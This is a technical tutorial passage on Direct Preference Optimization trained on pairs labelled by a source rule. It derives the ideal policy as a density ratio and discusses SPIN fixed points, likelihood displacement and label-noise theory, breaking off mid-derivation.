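# What preference optimization learns when a rule, not a judge, picks the preferred answer

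## Preference pairs labelled by a rule

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. It usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate worked examples. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, in the hope that the model will write better answers to new prompts.

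In the original method, a person reads both answers and picks the better one. Reading is slow and expensive, so many developers skip it. They might pair an answer from a large model with one from a small model and always label the large model's answer as preferred, whatever the two texts contain. This is a source rule, meaning that it picks the winner by which model, prompt, tool set-up or person produced each answer.

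A source rule is a proxy for the intended property, the quality the developer cares about, such as correctness. The rule can mislabel a pair, because small models sometimes succeed where large ones fail. Training on labels that are easy to produce and right more often than chance, but not reliably right, is called weak supervision. Source rules are an unusual case because two sources almost never differ only in the intended property. The large model may also write longer answers or use more headings. A feature that shows which model wrote an answer is called a source marker, and it may predict the label better than correctness does. A model trained on such pairs could become more correct, pick up the large model's style, or do some of both.

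### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. That model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

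$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 2 gives 88%.

Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to estimate $r$. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well while staying close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Specifically, they maximized the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The setting beta ($\beta$) controls the strength of this penalty.

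That problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, the rescaling constant, which would require a sum over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. No separate reward model is necessary. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\rho(y)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$:

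$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
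- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, whose weights never change.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference model: when it is large, a small shift in probability already satisfies the loss.
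- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets, $\beta$ times a log ratio, is the implicit reward of an answer. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the margin becomes 2 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.13. Each update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12 in this example. Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little further influence on training.

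Some recipes divide each log ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, so that long answers don't get large implicit rewards just for being long. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) use this version when they compare size-based labels with judged ones in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

The label only determines which answer the loss treats as $y_w$. The rest of the formula doesn't depend on who made that choice or why. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that both answers are sampled from the same starting model and that the labels come from human preferences that follow Bradley–Terry. A source rule violates both assumptions, because the two answers come from different distributions and the favoured source always wins, however close the answers are in quality. The loss can still be computed, and it will still decrease.

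### Source rules, checks and judgments

Preference labels differ in the information they require. A source rule needs only the record of where each answer came from. A check tests one property of the text, such as whether code passes its unit tests or whether the final number matches the answer key. A judgment label requires a person or a model to compare the two answers.

The three kinds of labelling differ in what can happen to the label when both answers are replaced with new ones from the same two sources. Under a source rule, the label cannot change. Under a check, it can change only if the new answers differ from the old ones in the tested aspect. Under a judgment, anything in the new text might change it.

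In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replace a judge's labels with a rule. They start from Tülu 3, an open recipe for the later stages of training, in which a set of strong models answers 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues keep the prompts and the starting model, but instead of scoring answers, they always choose the one from a model with 3 billion parameters over the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They admit that size is a noisy proxy for quality, since the smaller model will occasionally write the better answer.

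Judges also make noisy labels, since length and formatting sway them, as Curci and colleagues note, so a judge's label isn't necessarily more accurate than a rule's. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label on the same pairs. They prompted a base LLaMA model once to be, for example, harmless and once to be harmful, and marked the first output as chosen without reading it. They also had the same LLaMA model judge the pairs and re-label them. They then trained one model on each set of labels and asked GPT-4 which gave better answers. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced and judged the pairs, the model trained on rule labels won 86% of the harmlessness comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, it won only 55%, and it lost on story outlines, 36% to 64%. The smaller LLaMA was much better at following an instruction to be harmful than at recognizing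 harm in a finished text, an advantage that mostly disappeared with the larger one.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on language models that reason in Cantonese, found the opposite. It too began with a rule based on prompts. For each question, the model generated two answers under a system prompt that demanded an extremely detailed response, which were labelled positive, and two under the plain prompt, which were labelled negative. Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored all the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain answer scored higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed answer on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. Excluding ties, the rule was wrong on about 73% of prompts, which is worse than chance, so it doesn't qualify even as weak supervision. If judges favour longer answers, that bias should have helped the detailed ones, which makes the result harder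 to dismiss. The rule failed partly because the detailed prompt left this model with far fewer complete reasoning traces.

A prompt rule worked for Yang and colleagues but failed for Cheng and colleagues, probably because Yang's team explicitly asked for bad answers, while Cheng's team asked for more detail and assumed that quality would come with it.

### Mixed cases

After seeing those scores, Cheng and colleagues dropped the prompt rule and built a label that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. They ranked the four candidates for each prompt by a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. They then chose the highest-ranked candidate whose final answer was longer than the rejected one's.

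These labels are best described as a judge's labels with an added check. The judge's opinion varies from pair to pair, but in every pair that survives the check, the chosen answer is the longer one. A program that only counted characters in the final answers could therefore reproduce all the labels, just as a program that knew the sources could under a source rule. The benchmark's instructions were to reply with a single letter, and the share of replies that did so fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to their own selection procedure.

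*RPO* (2025) is a method for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. One model answers each question twice, with retrieval and without. In one of the method's two subsets of data, a pair is kept only if the answer without retrieval is wrong and the answer with retrieval is right. The chosen answer in that subset is always correct, but it is also always the retrieval-based one, so any trace that retrieval leaves in the text predicts the label as well as correctness does. A correctness check can therefore remove the wrong labels from a rule-made dataset and still leave the label linked to the answer's source.

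Filters also make the distinction between a rule and a judge slightly less clear. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a rule that picks the preferred answer by its source. The developers also screen the chosen answers for off-topic material and for signs that another company's model wrote them, but they don't screen the rejected answers. The rule still determines which answer is preferred, but the filter adds another difference between the two sides, because phrases that reveal another company's model can now appear only in the rejected answers.

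So for any dataset of pairs, it helps to ask both how someone produced the labels and which features of the text predict them. A careful answer to the first question does not settle the second.

### Source rules in use

The source rules in circulation differ a good deal in how much comes along with the intended property. At the tidy end is the contrast between two prompts in *RLCD*. The model is the same on both sides, and the two prompts may differ in one word, "harmless" against "harmful". Yang and colleagues made this closeness a design criterion, to keep differences unrelated to the desired attribute out of the pairs. (They trained a preference model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning, so theirs is a source rule but not a case of DPO.)

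The next rule prefers a larger model's answer to a smaller model's. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, the developers took 200,000 prompts and used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to write every chosen answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter one to write every rejected answer, reasoning traces included. They chose this rule partly because a judge works best with a varied pool of models, and few models had openly available reasoning traces. For the non-reasoning version, they combined the rule with judged pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose DPO stage reused the same 32B-over-0.6B pairs. The two Qwen models belong to one family, which limits the differences in style but hardly removes them. With a fiftyfold gap in size, their answers may well differ in length, fluency and repetition as well as in reasoning.

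In Intel's Orca pairs, a public dataset, the chosen and rejected answers come from different developers' models. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones, according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The two models' answers can differ in house style, typical length and refusal habits as well as in quality.

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, labels existing text as preferred over the model's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, take the answers in a fine-tuning dataset as chosen, generate the rejected ones with the current model, train, and repeat with the updated model. With a logistic loss, their objective has the same form as DPO's, and *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a software toolkit for this kind of training, implements it as DPO on such pairs.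 Both works present the rule as human text over machine text, but the "human" text in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from UltraChat200k, a dataset of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. Their experiments were therefore much closer to a test of preferring a stronger model's text over a weaker one's.

Character training aims to give an assistant a personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find room for levity in serious topics. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answers with the constitution in view, and the model in training writes the rejected answers without it. Each pair therefore differs in both model and prompt, and the labels can't be used to separate the effect of the constitution from GLM's ordinary way of writing. The intended property here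 is itself a style, so "style" can't also be the name for the differences the developer didn't want. A source marker is any feature other than the intended property that gives away an answer's source, which in character training means GLM's writing habits and not the humour.

Under the remaining rule, a tool-assisted answer beats an unaided one. *RPO* uses a similar rule but adds a correctness check. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a study of models that use tools they do not need, describes preference pairs that favour attempts with at most one tool call over attempts at the same prompt with excessive tool use. Whether the tool-assisted answer should win evidently depends on the question.

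### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer who wants correct answers applies the pure tool rule. A model answers each question twice, once with a search tool and once without, and the developer always marks the tool-assisted answer as chosen. Tool-assisted answers are correct 80% of the time and carry citations 90% of the time. Unaided answers are correct 60% of the time and carry citations 10% of the time. Citations are a source marker because they indicate whether an answer used the tool, but within each source, answers with and without citations are equally likely to be correct.

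Multiplying the percentages gives the mix of answers on each side:

| Answer | Tool-assisted (always chosen) | Unaided (always rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with citations | 72% | 6% |
| Correct, without citations | 8% | 54% |
| Wrong, with citations | 18% | 4% |
| Wrong, without citations | 2% | 36% |

Suppose also that whether one answer in a pair is correct is independent of whether the other is. Then only the chosen answer is correct in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4), and only the rejected answer is correct in 12% (0.2 × 0.6). In the remaining 56%, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so the label doesn't reflect a difference in correctness.

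How well does each feature predict the label? Curci and colleagues derive a formula for this. Guess that the answer with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both answers have it or neither does. If a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected answers have the feature, and $p_c$ is the larger, the guess is right with probability

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_c - p_r)$$

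This gives 60% for correctness and 90% for citations. In practice, both sources would get the same hard questions wrong, so more pairs would be equal in correctness and the 32–12–56 split would change. The two percentages would stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the two averages.

To tell correctness apart from the presence of citations, a model needs pairs in which one answer is correct and only the other has citations. The wrong answer with citations is preferred in 9.7% of all pairs (0.18 × 0.54), and the correct answer without them is preferred in 0.3% (0.08 × 0.04). The label therefore favors the answer with citations about thirty times as often as the correct one in these pairs.

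## What DPO learns in the ideal case: the difference between two sources

The Bradley–Terry model can describe preferences set by a source rule, even though the favoured source always wins. The DPO loss contains only the two texts, not the names of their sources, and often either source could have written either text. Someone who reads a pair without its labels can therefore only estimate which answer is the chosen one. The correct estimate follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with a hidden score that measures how much more likely the favoured source is than the other to write a given text.

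### Deriving the ideal policy

Let $A$ be the source of the chosen answers and $B$ the source of the rejected answers. For a fixed prompt, let $A(y)$ and $B(y)$ be the probabilities that $A$ and $B$ give answer $y$. Assume the two sources answer independently.

Now take a finished pair, hide the labels, and call the texts $y_1$ and $y_2$. There are two ways the pair could have come about. Either $A$ wrote $y_1$ and $B$ wrote $y_2$, which has probability $A(y_1)B(y_2)$, or it was the other way round, which has probability $A(y_2)B(y_1)$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $y_1$ is the chosen answer is

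$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{A(y_1)B(y_2)}{A(y_1)B(y_2) + A(y_2)B(y_1)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $A(y_1)B(y_2)$ leaves a logistic function:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{A(y_1)}{B(y_1)} - \log\frac{A(y_2)}{B(y_2)}\right)$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(A/B)$ as the score. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) derives it as a step towards a broader theorem about DPO.

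The next step is to find the margin that minimizes the loss. Consider all the times this pair of texts could turn up in an endless dataset. Let $a$ be the share in which $y_1$ is the chosen answer and $b$ the share in which $y_2$ is. If the model gives $y_1$ a margin of $m$ over $y_2$, these pairs contribute

$$a\log(1+e^{-m}) + b\log(1+e^{m})$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = \log(a/b)$, a lemma that Chen and colleagues prove in their analysis of SPIN. Here $a/b$ is $A(y_1)B(y_2)$ divided by $A(y_2)B(y_1)$, so the best margin is the difference between the two scores above. Since the margin is also the difference between two implicit rewards, the implicit reward of every answer must equal $\log(A/B)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Solving for the trained model's probabilities gives the ideal policy (a policy is a model's distribution over answers):

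$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{A(y)}{B(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result depends on four conditions:

- Both sources, and the reference model, can produce the same answers. If only $A$ could write some answer, its ratio is infinite.
- There is enough data to cover all those answers.
- The model can represent the ratio, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.
- Given the prompt, the two answers are independent. Two models that answer separately meet this condition, but a filter that compares the answers can break it, as when Cheng and colleagues kept only pairs whose chosen answer was the longer one.

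Won and colleagues checked the theory in a toy setting that meets these conditions, where the "answers" were numbered classes with known probabilities. They constructed $B$ so that the theory predicted a particular final policy, sampled pairs, labelled them by source and trained with several losses. DPO came closer to the predicted policy than four other preference losses, SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO.

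Statisticians call this kind of problem density-ratio estimation, which means working out, from samples, how much likelier each item is under one distribution than another. A common method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that DPO is a case of this method, and they construct a family of alternative losses. With enough model capacity, every loss in the family has the same ideal policy as DPO. Switching losses could help a limited model, but it wouldn't change which differences between the sources an ideal model learns.

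### Correctness and citations

The formula has no term for quality, so a feature affects the ideal policy if it changes the ratio $A/B$, whether or not the developer cares about it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler kind of model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features. If an irrelevant feature is more common on the chosen side, the best weight for it is generally not zero. In the paper's approximation, which assumes small margins, the weights grow in proportion to $2/\beta$. Even unlimited data from the same sources wouldn't remove the weight on an irrelevant feature, because that weight is a property of the sources.

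The tool-rule example shows how large the effect can be. Tool-assisted answers are correct 80% of the time and have citations 90% of the time, compared with 60% and 10% for unaided answers. If we assume for simplicity that these rates are the same for every prompt, a correct answer gets $\log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29$ from its correctness, and a wrong one gets $\log(0.2/0.4) = -0.69$. Being correct is worth the difference, 0.98 nats (units of natural logarithm). Having citations is worth $\log(0.9/0.1) - \log(0.1/0.9) = 4.39$ nats.

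Because the two features are independent within each source, their contributions to the score add. A wrong answer with citations scores 1.50, and a correct answer without them scores −1.91. The difference of 3.41 means the wrong answer is chosen in 97% of such pairs, the thirty-to-one ratio from before. In the ideal case, DPO learns this preference because it accurately describes the data.

How far does the policy then move? Suppose that the unaided model, $B$, is also the reference model. At $\beta = 1$ the two copies of $B$ cancel and the ideal policy is simply $A$, with 80% correct and 90% cited. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is proportional to $A^2/B$, which exaggerates everything that distinguishes $A$ from $B$. For independent yes-or-no features, the rule is easiest to state in log-odds, the log of the probability of "yes" over the probability of "no":

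$$\text{logit}_{\pi^*} = \text{logit}_B + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B\right)$$

The policy covers half the distance from $B$ to $A$ at $\beta = 2$, the whole distance at $\beta = 1$, and ten times that distance at $\beta = 0.1$.

| β | Correct | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

Overshoot at $\beta = 0.5$ makes the model correct more often than the source it learned from, but only if the model can tell correct answers from wrong ones. If it can recognize citations but cannot judge correctness, the best it can do is raise the probability of all answers with citations by the same factor, whether they are correct or wrong. The share of answers with citations then follows the last column of the table, while the share of correct answers stays at 60% for every value of $\beta$.

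The training loss would hardly reveal the difference. It starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.168 for the ideal model, which uses both features, and to 0.179 for the model that recognizes only citations. A model that learned correctness alone would only reach 0.646. A developer who watched only the loss would conclude that the citation model was nearly perfect and the correctness model was a failure.

### The choice of reference model

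The reference model is often neither $A$ nor $B$, in which case the ideal policy applies the difference between the sources to the reference model. For example, if the reference model is correct 90% of the time, more often than either source, and cites in half its answers, then the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ is correct 96% of the time. Pairs written by two weak models could therefore, in principle, improve a stronger one. The same step also raises citations from 50% to 99%.

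Another common choice is a reference model that already resembles $A$. When the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference. If the fine-tuned model matches $A$ exactly, the ideal policy is $A \times (A/B)^{1/\beta}$, which overshoots $A$ at every $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives 91% correct and 99.9% cited, the same as $\beta = 1/2$ with $B$ as the reference.

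Won and colleagues turn the formula around and ask which source of rejected answers would lead to a given target. When the chosen answers come from the reference model, the answer is

$$B(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

For instance, a developer might have a reference model that is 80% correct and 90% cited, and want to raise correctness to 91% without changing the citations. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal rejected source would be 60% correct and, like the reference model, 90% cited. Won and colleagues acknowledge that the formula requires the target policy, and that a developer who had that wouldn't need DPO.

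### SPIN's fixed point

SPIN, the self-play method that prefers dataset answers to the model's own, is the purest application of the formula. The rejected source is the current model, which is also the reference model, so both change from round to round. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{A(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $A$ is now the distribution of the dataset's answers. If $\pi_t$ equals $A$, the ratio is one everywhere and nothing changes. This is the fixed point, the policy at which the process stops. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of these methods, accordingly describes SPIN as a form of imitation that recovers the policy behind the demonstrations.

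A fixed point is only useful if the process gets there, and that depends on $\beta$. Let $g_t$ be the gap in log-odds between the data and the model on some feature. Each round moves the model by $g_t/\beta$, so the remaining gap is

$$g_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) g_t$$

The gap closes in one round with $\beta = 1$ and shrinks by a fifth each round with $\beta = 5$. Between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots, but by less each round. At exactly 0.5, the overshoot never shrinks, so correctness in the example would keep alternating between 60% and 91%. Below 0.5, the gap grows each round.

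Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for the first three rounds. If training had reached the ideal policy each time, the gap would have changed sign and grown ninefold per round. Instead, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, then 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. Training must have stopped far short of the optimum, which is plausible with two passes over the data and a small learning rate. The formula with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore greatly exaggerates how far a typical run moves the model.

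Chen and colleagues think the gains shrank because the model was approaching its limit. That may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last one. Both changes would have slowed the model's improvement anyway.

At the fixed point, the model reproduces everything about the dataset's answers, including their style. One of Chen and colleagues' sample outputs shows how a model can learn the style first. The question asked how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compared with its neighbours'. The dataset's answer was a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data, followed by advice to check official statistics. The starting model cited "the given material", although the question came with none. After three rounds of SPIN, the model began with the disclaimer but, instead of stopping there,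 went on to give a growth forecast of about 2.3% a year, attributed to a 2019 PwC report. This is a single example, and others in the same paper show real corrections.

Later work disputes whether SPIN is stable near its fixed point. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) says the objective becomes constant there, so any policy is optimal. This is true if the two answers in each pair are the same text. It is also true for a linear loss, because the average reward is then the same on both sides whatever the policy. But Chen and colleagues used the logistic loss, and their proof shows that it still has a minimum at the matching policy. A weaker version of the concern still applies in practice, because the labels are almost random near the fixed point and a finite dataset therefore contains mostly noise. *SPACE* (2025) also describes the optimization as unstable, and classifies each answer separately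 as real or synthetic instead of comparing answers within pairs.

### Margins that keep growing

The ideal policy exists only when the sources overlap. If every tool-assisted answer had citations and no unaided answer did, the ratio $A/B$ would be infinite or zero, and a larger margin would always lower the loss. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the weight on each pair's update is positive at every margin, so training keeps widening the margin.

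Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve this. In Kim and colleagues' version of the formula, the ideal odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the label's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the label is certain, its odds are infinite, and raising them to any positive power leaves them infinite. So a perfectly separable dataset has no finite optimum at any $\beta$, even though $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model near its reference.

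Real datasets are nearly always separable in this sense, even if the sources overlap. A long answer almost never occurs twice, so each text in the dataset appears on one side only. A large enough model could memorize which side each text is on and increase every margin indefinitely. In practice, the margins are limited by the length of training, the learning rate, and the weights, which decline as the margins grow. A pair with a margin of 10 has a weight of only 0.00005. Which features the model learns before training stops therefore depends on the path of learning, which the ideal formula doesn't describe.

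### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls even more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls.

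Some displacement is compatible with the ideal case. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answers less likely, but the argument works only for a particular reference model. If the chosen answers come from the reference model itself, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

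A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model makes these answers less likely on average. In the tool example with $A$ as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy lowers their average log-probability by 0.40. With $B$ as the reference, the ideal policy is $A$, and their average log-probability rises by 1.85. So it is normal for the chosen answers' log-probability to drop if the model was first fine-tuned on them, but if the reference model is the rejected source, a drop indicates that training has departed from the ideal at $\beta = 1$.

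Razin and colleagues found much larger drops in very simple experiments. They gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained on one such prompt at a time. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

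The way a language model computes probabilities explains displacement. Each token has a vector, and the model scores a token by how well its vector aligns with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves that state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with a third token's vector. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. Pairs with a high score contributed most to displacement.

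The effect can be harmful outside toy settings. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this drop more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer an explanation based on coverage. A dataset contains perhaps two of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt. They prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a different problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model applies only to answers in the dataset. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high, the optimal solutions to that problem reduce the probability of every answer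 in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its original value. They don't prove that training will find one of these solutions.

Their experiment shows that the drop continues once it has begun. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes over the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the other three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that strengthens the penalty as an answer loses probability, the figure after four passes was 51.0%. They ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, with a very low $\beta$ of 0.01, which lets the model drift unusually far from the original.

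Other measurements suggest that much of the margin comes from pushing the rejected answers down. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, standard DPO ended with an implicit reward of about +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones. The chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model, though by less than earlier in training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes training with an added supervised term that keeps the probability of the chosen answers steady. The reward for chosen answers stayed within 0.08 of zero, while the reward for rejected answers fell to −14.2. Under a source rule, a model trained this way may learn to avoid the habits of $B$ without learning much from $A$, and the probability it takes from $B$'s answers can go to text that neither source would write.

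Won and colleagues argue that displacement isn't always bad. They suggest that general instruction-following requires a model to spread its probability over more varied answers, which makes each chosen answer less likely. They tested this by comparing DPO with a variant that forces the chosen answers to become more likely. The variant did worse than most DPO runs on two instruction-following benchmarks but better on a set of question-answering tasks. The experiment only weakly supports their explanation, because they describe the theoretical link as qualitative and the variant differs from DPO in other ways too. The results do fit earlier findings, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarizes, that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer will likely move to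 a wrong one.

By the ideal formula, a source rule works best when its two sources differ only in the intended property, because then the model has no other markers to learn. But such sources may write very similar answers, and Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in pairs like these.

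## When mislabelled pairs cancel out

A source rule can mislabel many pairs and still teach a model the intended property. In every 100 pairs of the tool example, the chosen answer is more correct in 32 and the rejected answer in 12, so the label is wrong in 27% of the pairs that differ in correctness (12 of 44). Suppose for now that both sources write in the same style. The 12 pairs that push the model towards wrong answers cancel 12 of the 32 that push it towards correct ones, leaving a net 20 to teach correctness. The remaining pairs are equal in correctness and push in random directions, so they average out over a large dataset.

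Whether the errors cancel depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many.

### Kinds of label noise

Statisticians call errors in training labels "label noise" and classify them by what the chance of an error depends on.

With random flips, every label has the same chance of being wrong. An annotator who compares answers carefully but sometimes clicks the wrong button produces this kind of noise. So does a researcher who swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 40% of pairs to test how label noise affects a training method.

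With class-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the true label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality, which amounts to a source rule. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, the label is always right when the first answer is better and always wrong when the second is better. This imbalance doesn't matter for preference pairs, because swapping two answers only changes the sign of the margin between them, so shuffling their order leaves the loss unchanged. After the shuffle, the label is equally likely to be wrong whichever position holds the better answer, and the error rate is the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer. Nishimori and colleagues prove that class-dependent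 noise in pairs is equivalent to random flips.

With content-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the text. A judge that likes long answers, for instance, makes most of its mistakes when the shorter answer is better. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the best classifier stays the same as long as the chance of an error is below one half for every example. Under that condition, most labels for each pair would still favour the better answer. But a clear preference may look weaker than a slight one if its labels are noisier. Preferences keep their order of strength if errors are most common where the choice is closest, which is plausible for human annotators.

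Mutual contamination describes two collections that mix good and bad examples in different proportions, instead of describing individual flips. The label shows only which collection an example came from. This fits source rules most directly, because the label identifies the source and the sources differ in accuracy, for example 80% for one and 60% for the other. Random and class-dependent flips are special cases, because flipping some labels in two pure collections produces two mixed ones.

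### Why the ranking survives

A physics paper gives a clear proof of the favourable result for mutual contamination. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know whether a quark or a gluon started each one. They cannot label individual jets in real data, but some types of collision produce a larger share of quark jets than others. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved that the best classifier for telling two such mixed samples apart is also the best for telling quark jets from gluon jets, even if the proportions in each sample are unknown.

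The same proof works for answers. For a given prompt, let $G(y)$ be the probability that a good answer is the text $y$, and $N(y)$ the probability that a bad answer is. A share $a$ of the favoured source's answers are good, compared with a smaller share $b$ of the other source's:

$$A = aG + (1-a)N, \qquad B = bG + (1-b)N, \qquad a > b$$

Divide both by $N(y)$ and write $L = G(y)/N(y)$, which measures how strongly the text points to a good answer:

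$$\frac{A(y)}{B(y)} = \frac{aL + 1 - a}{bL + 1 - b}$$

The derivative with respect to $L$ is

$$\frac{a-b}{(bL+1-b)^2}$$

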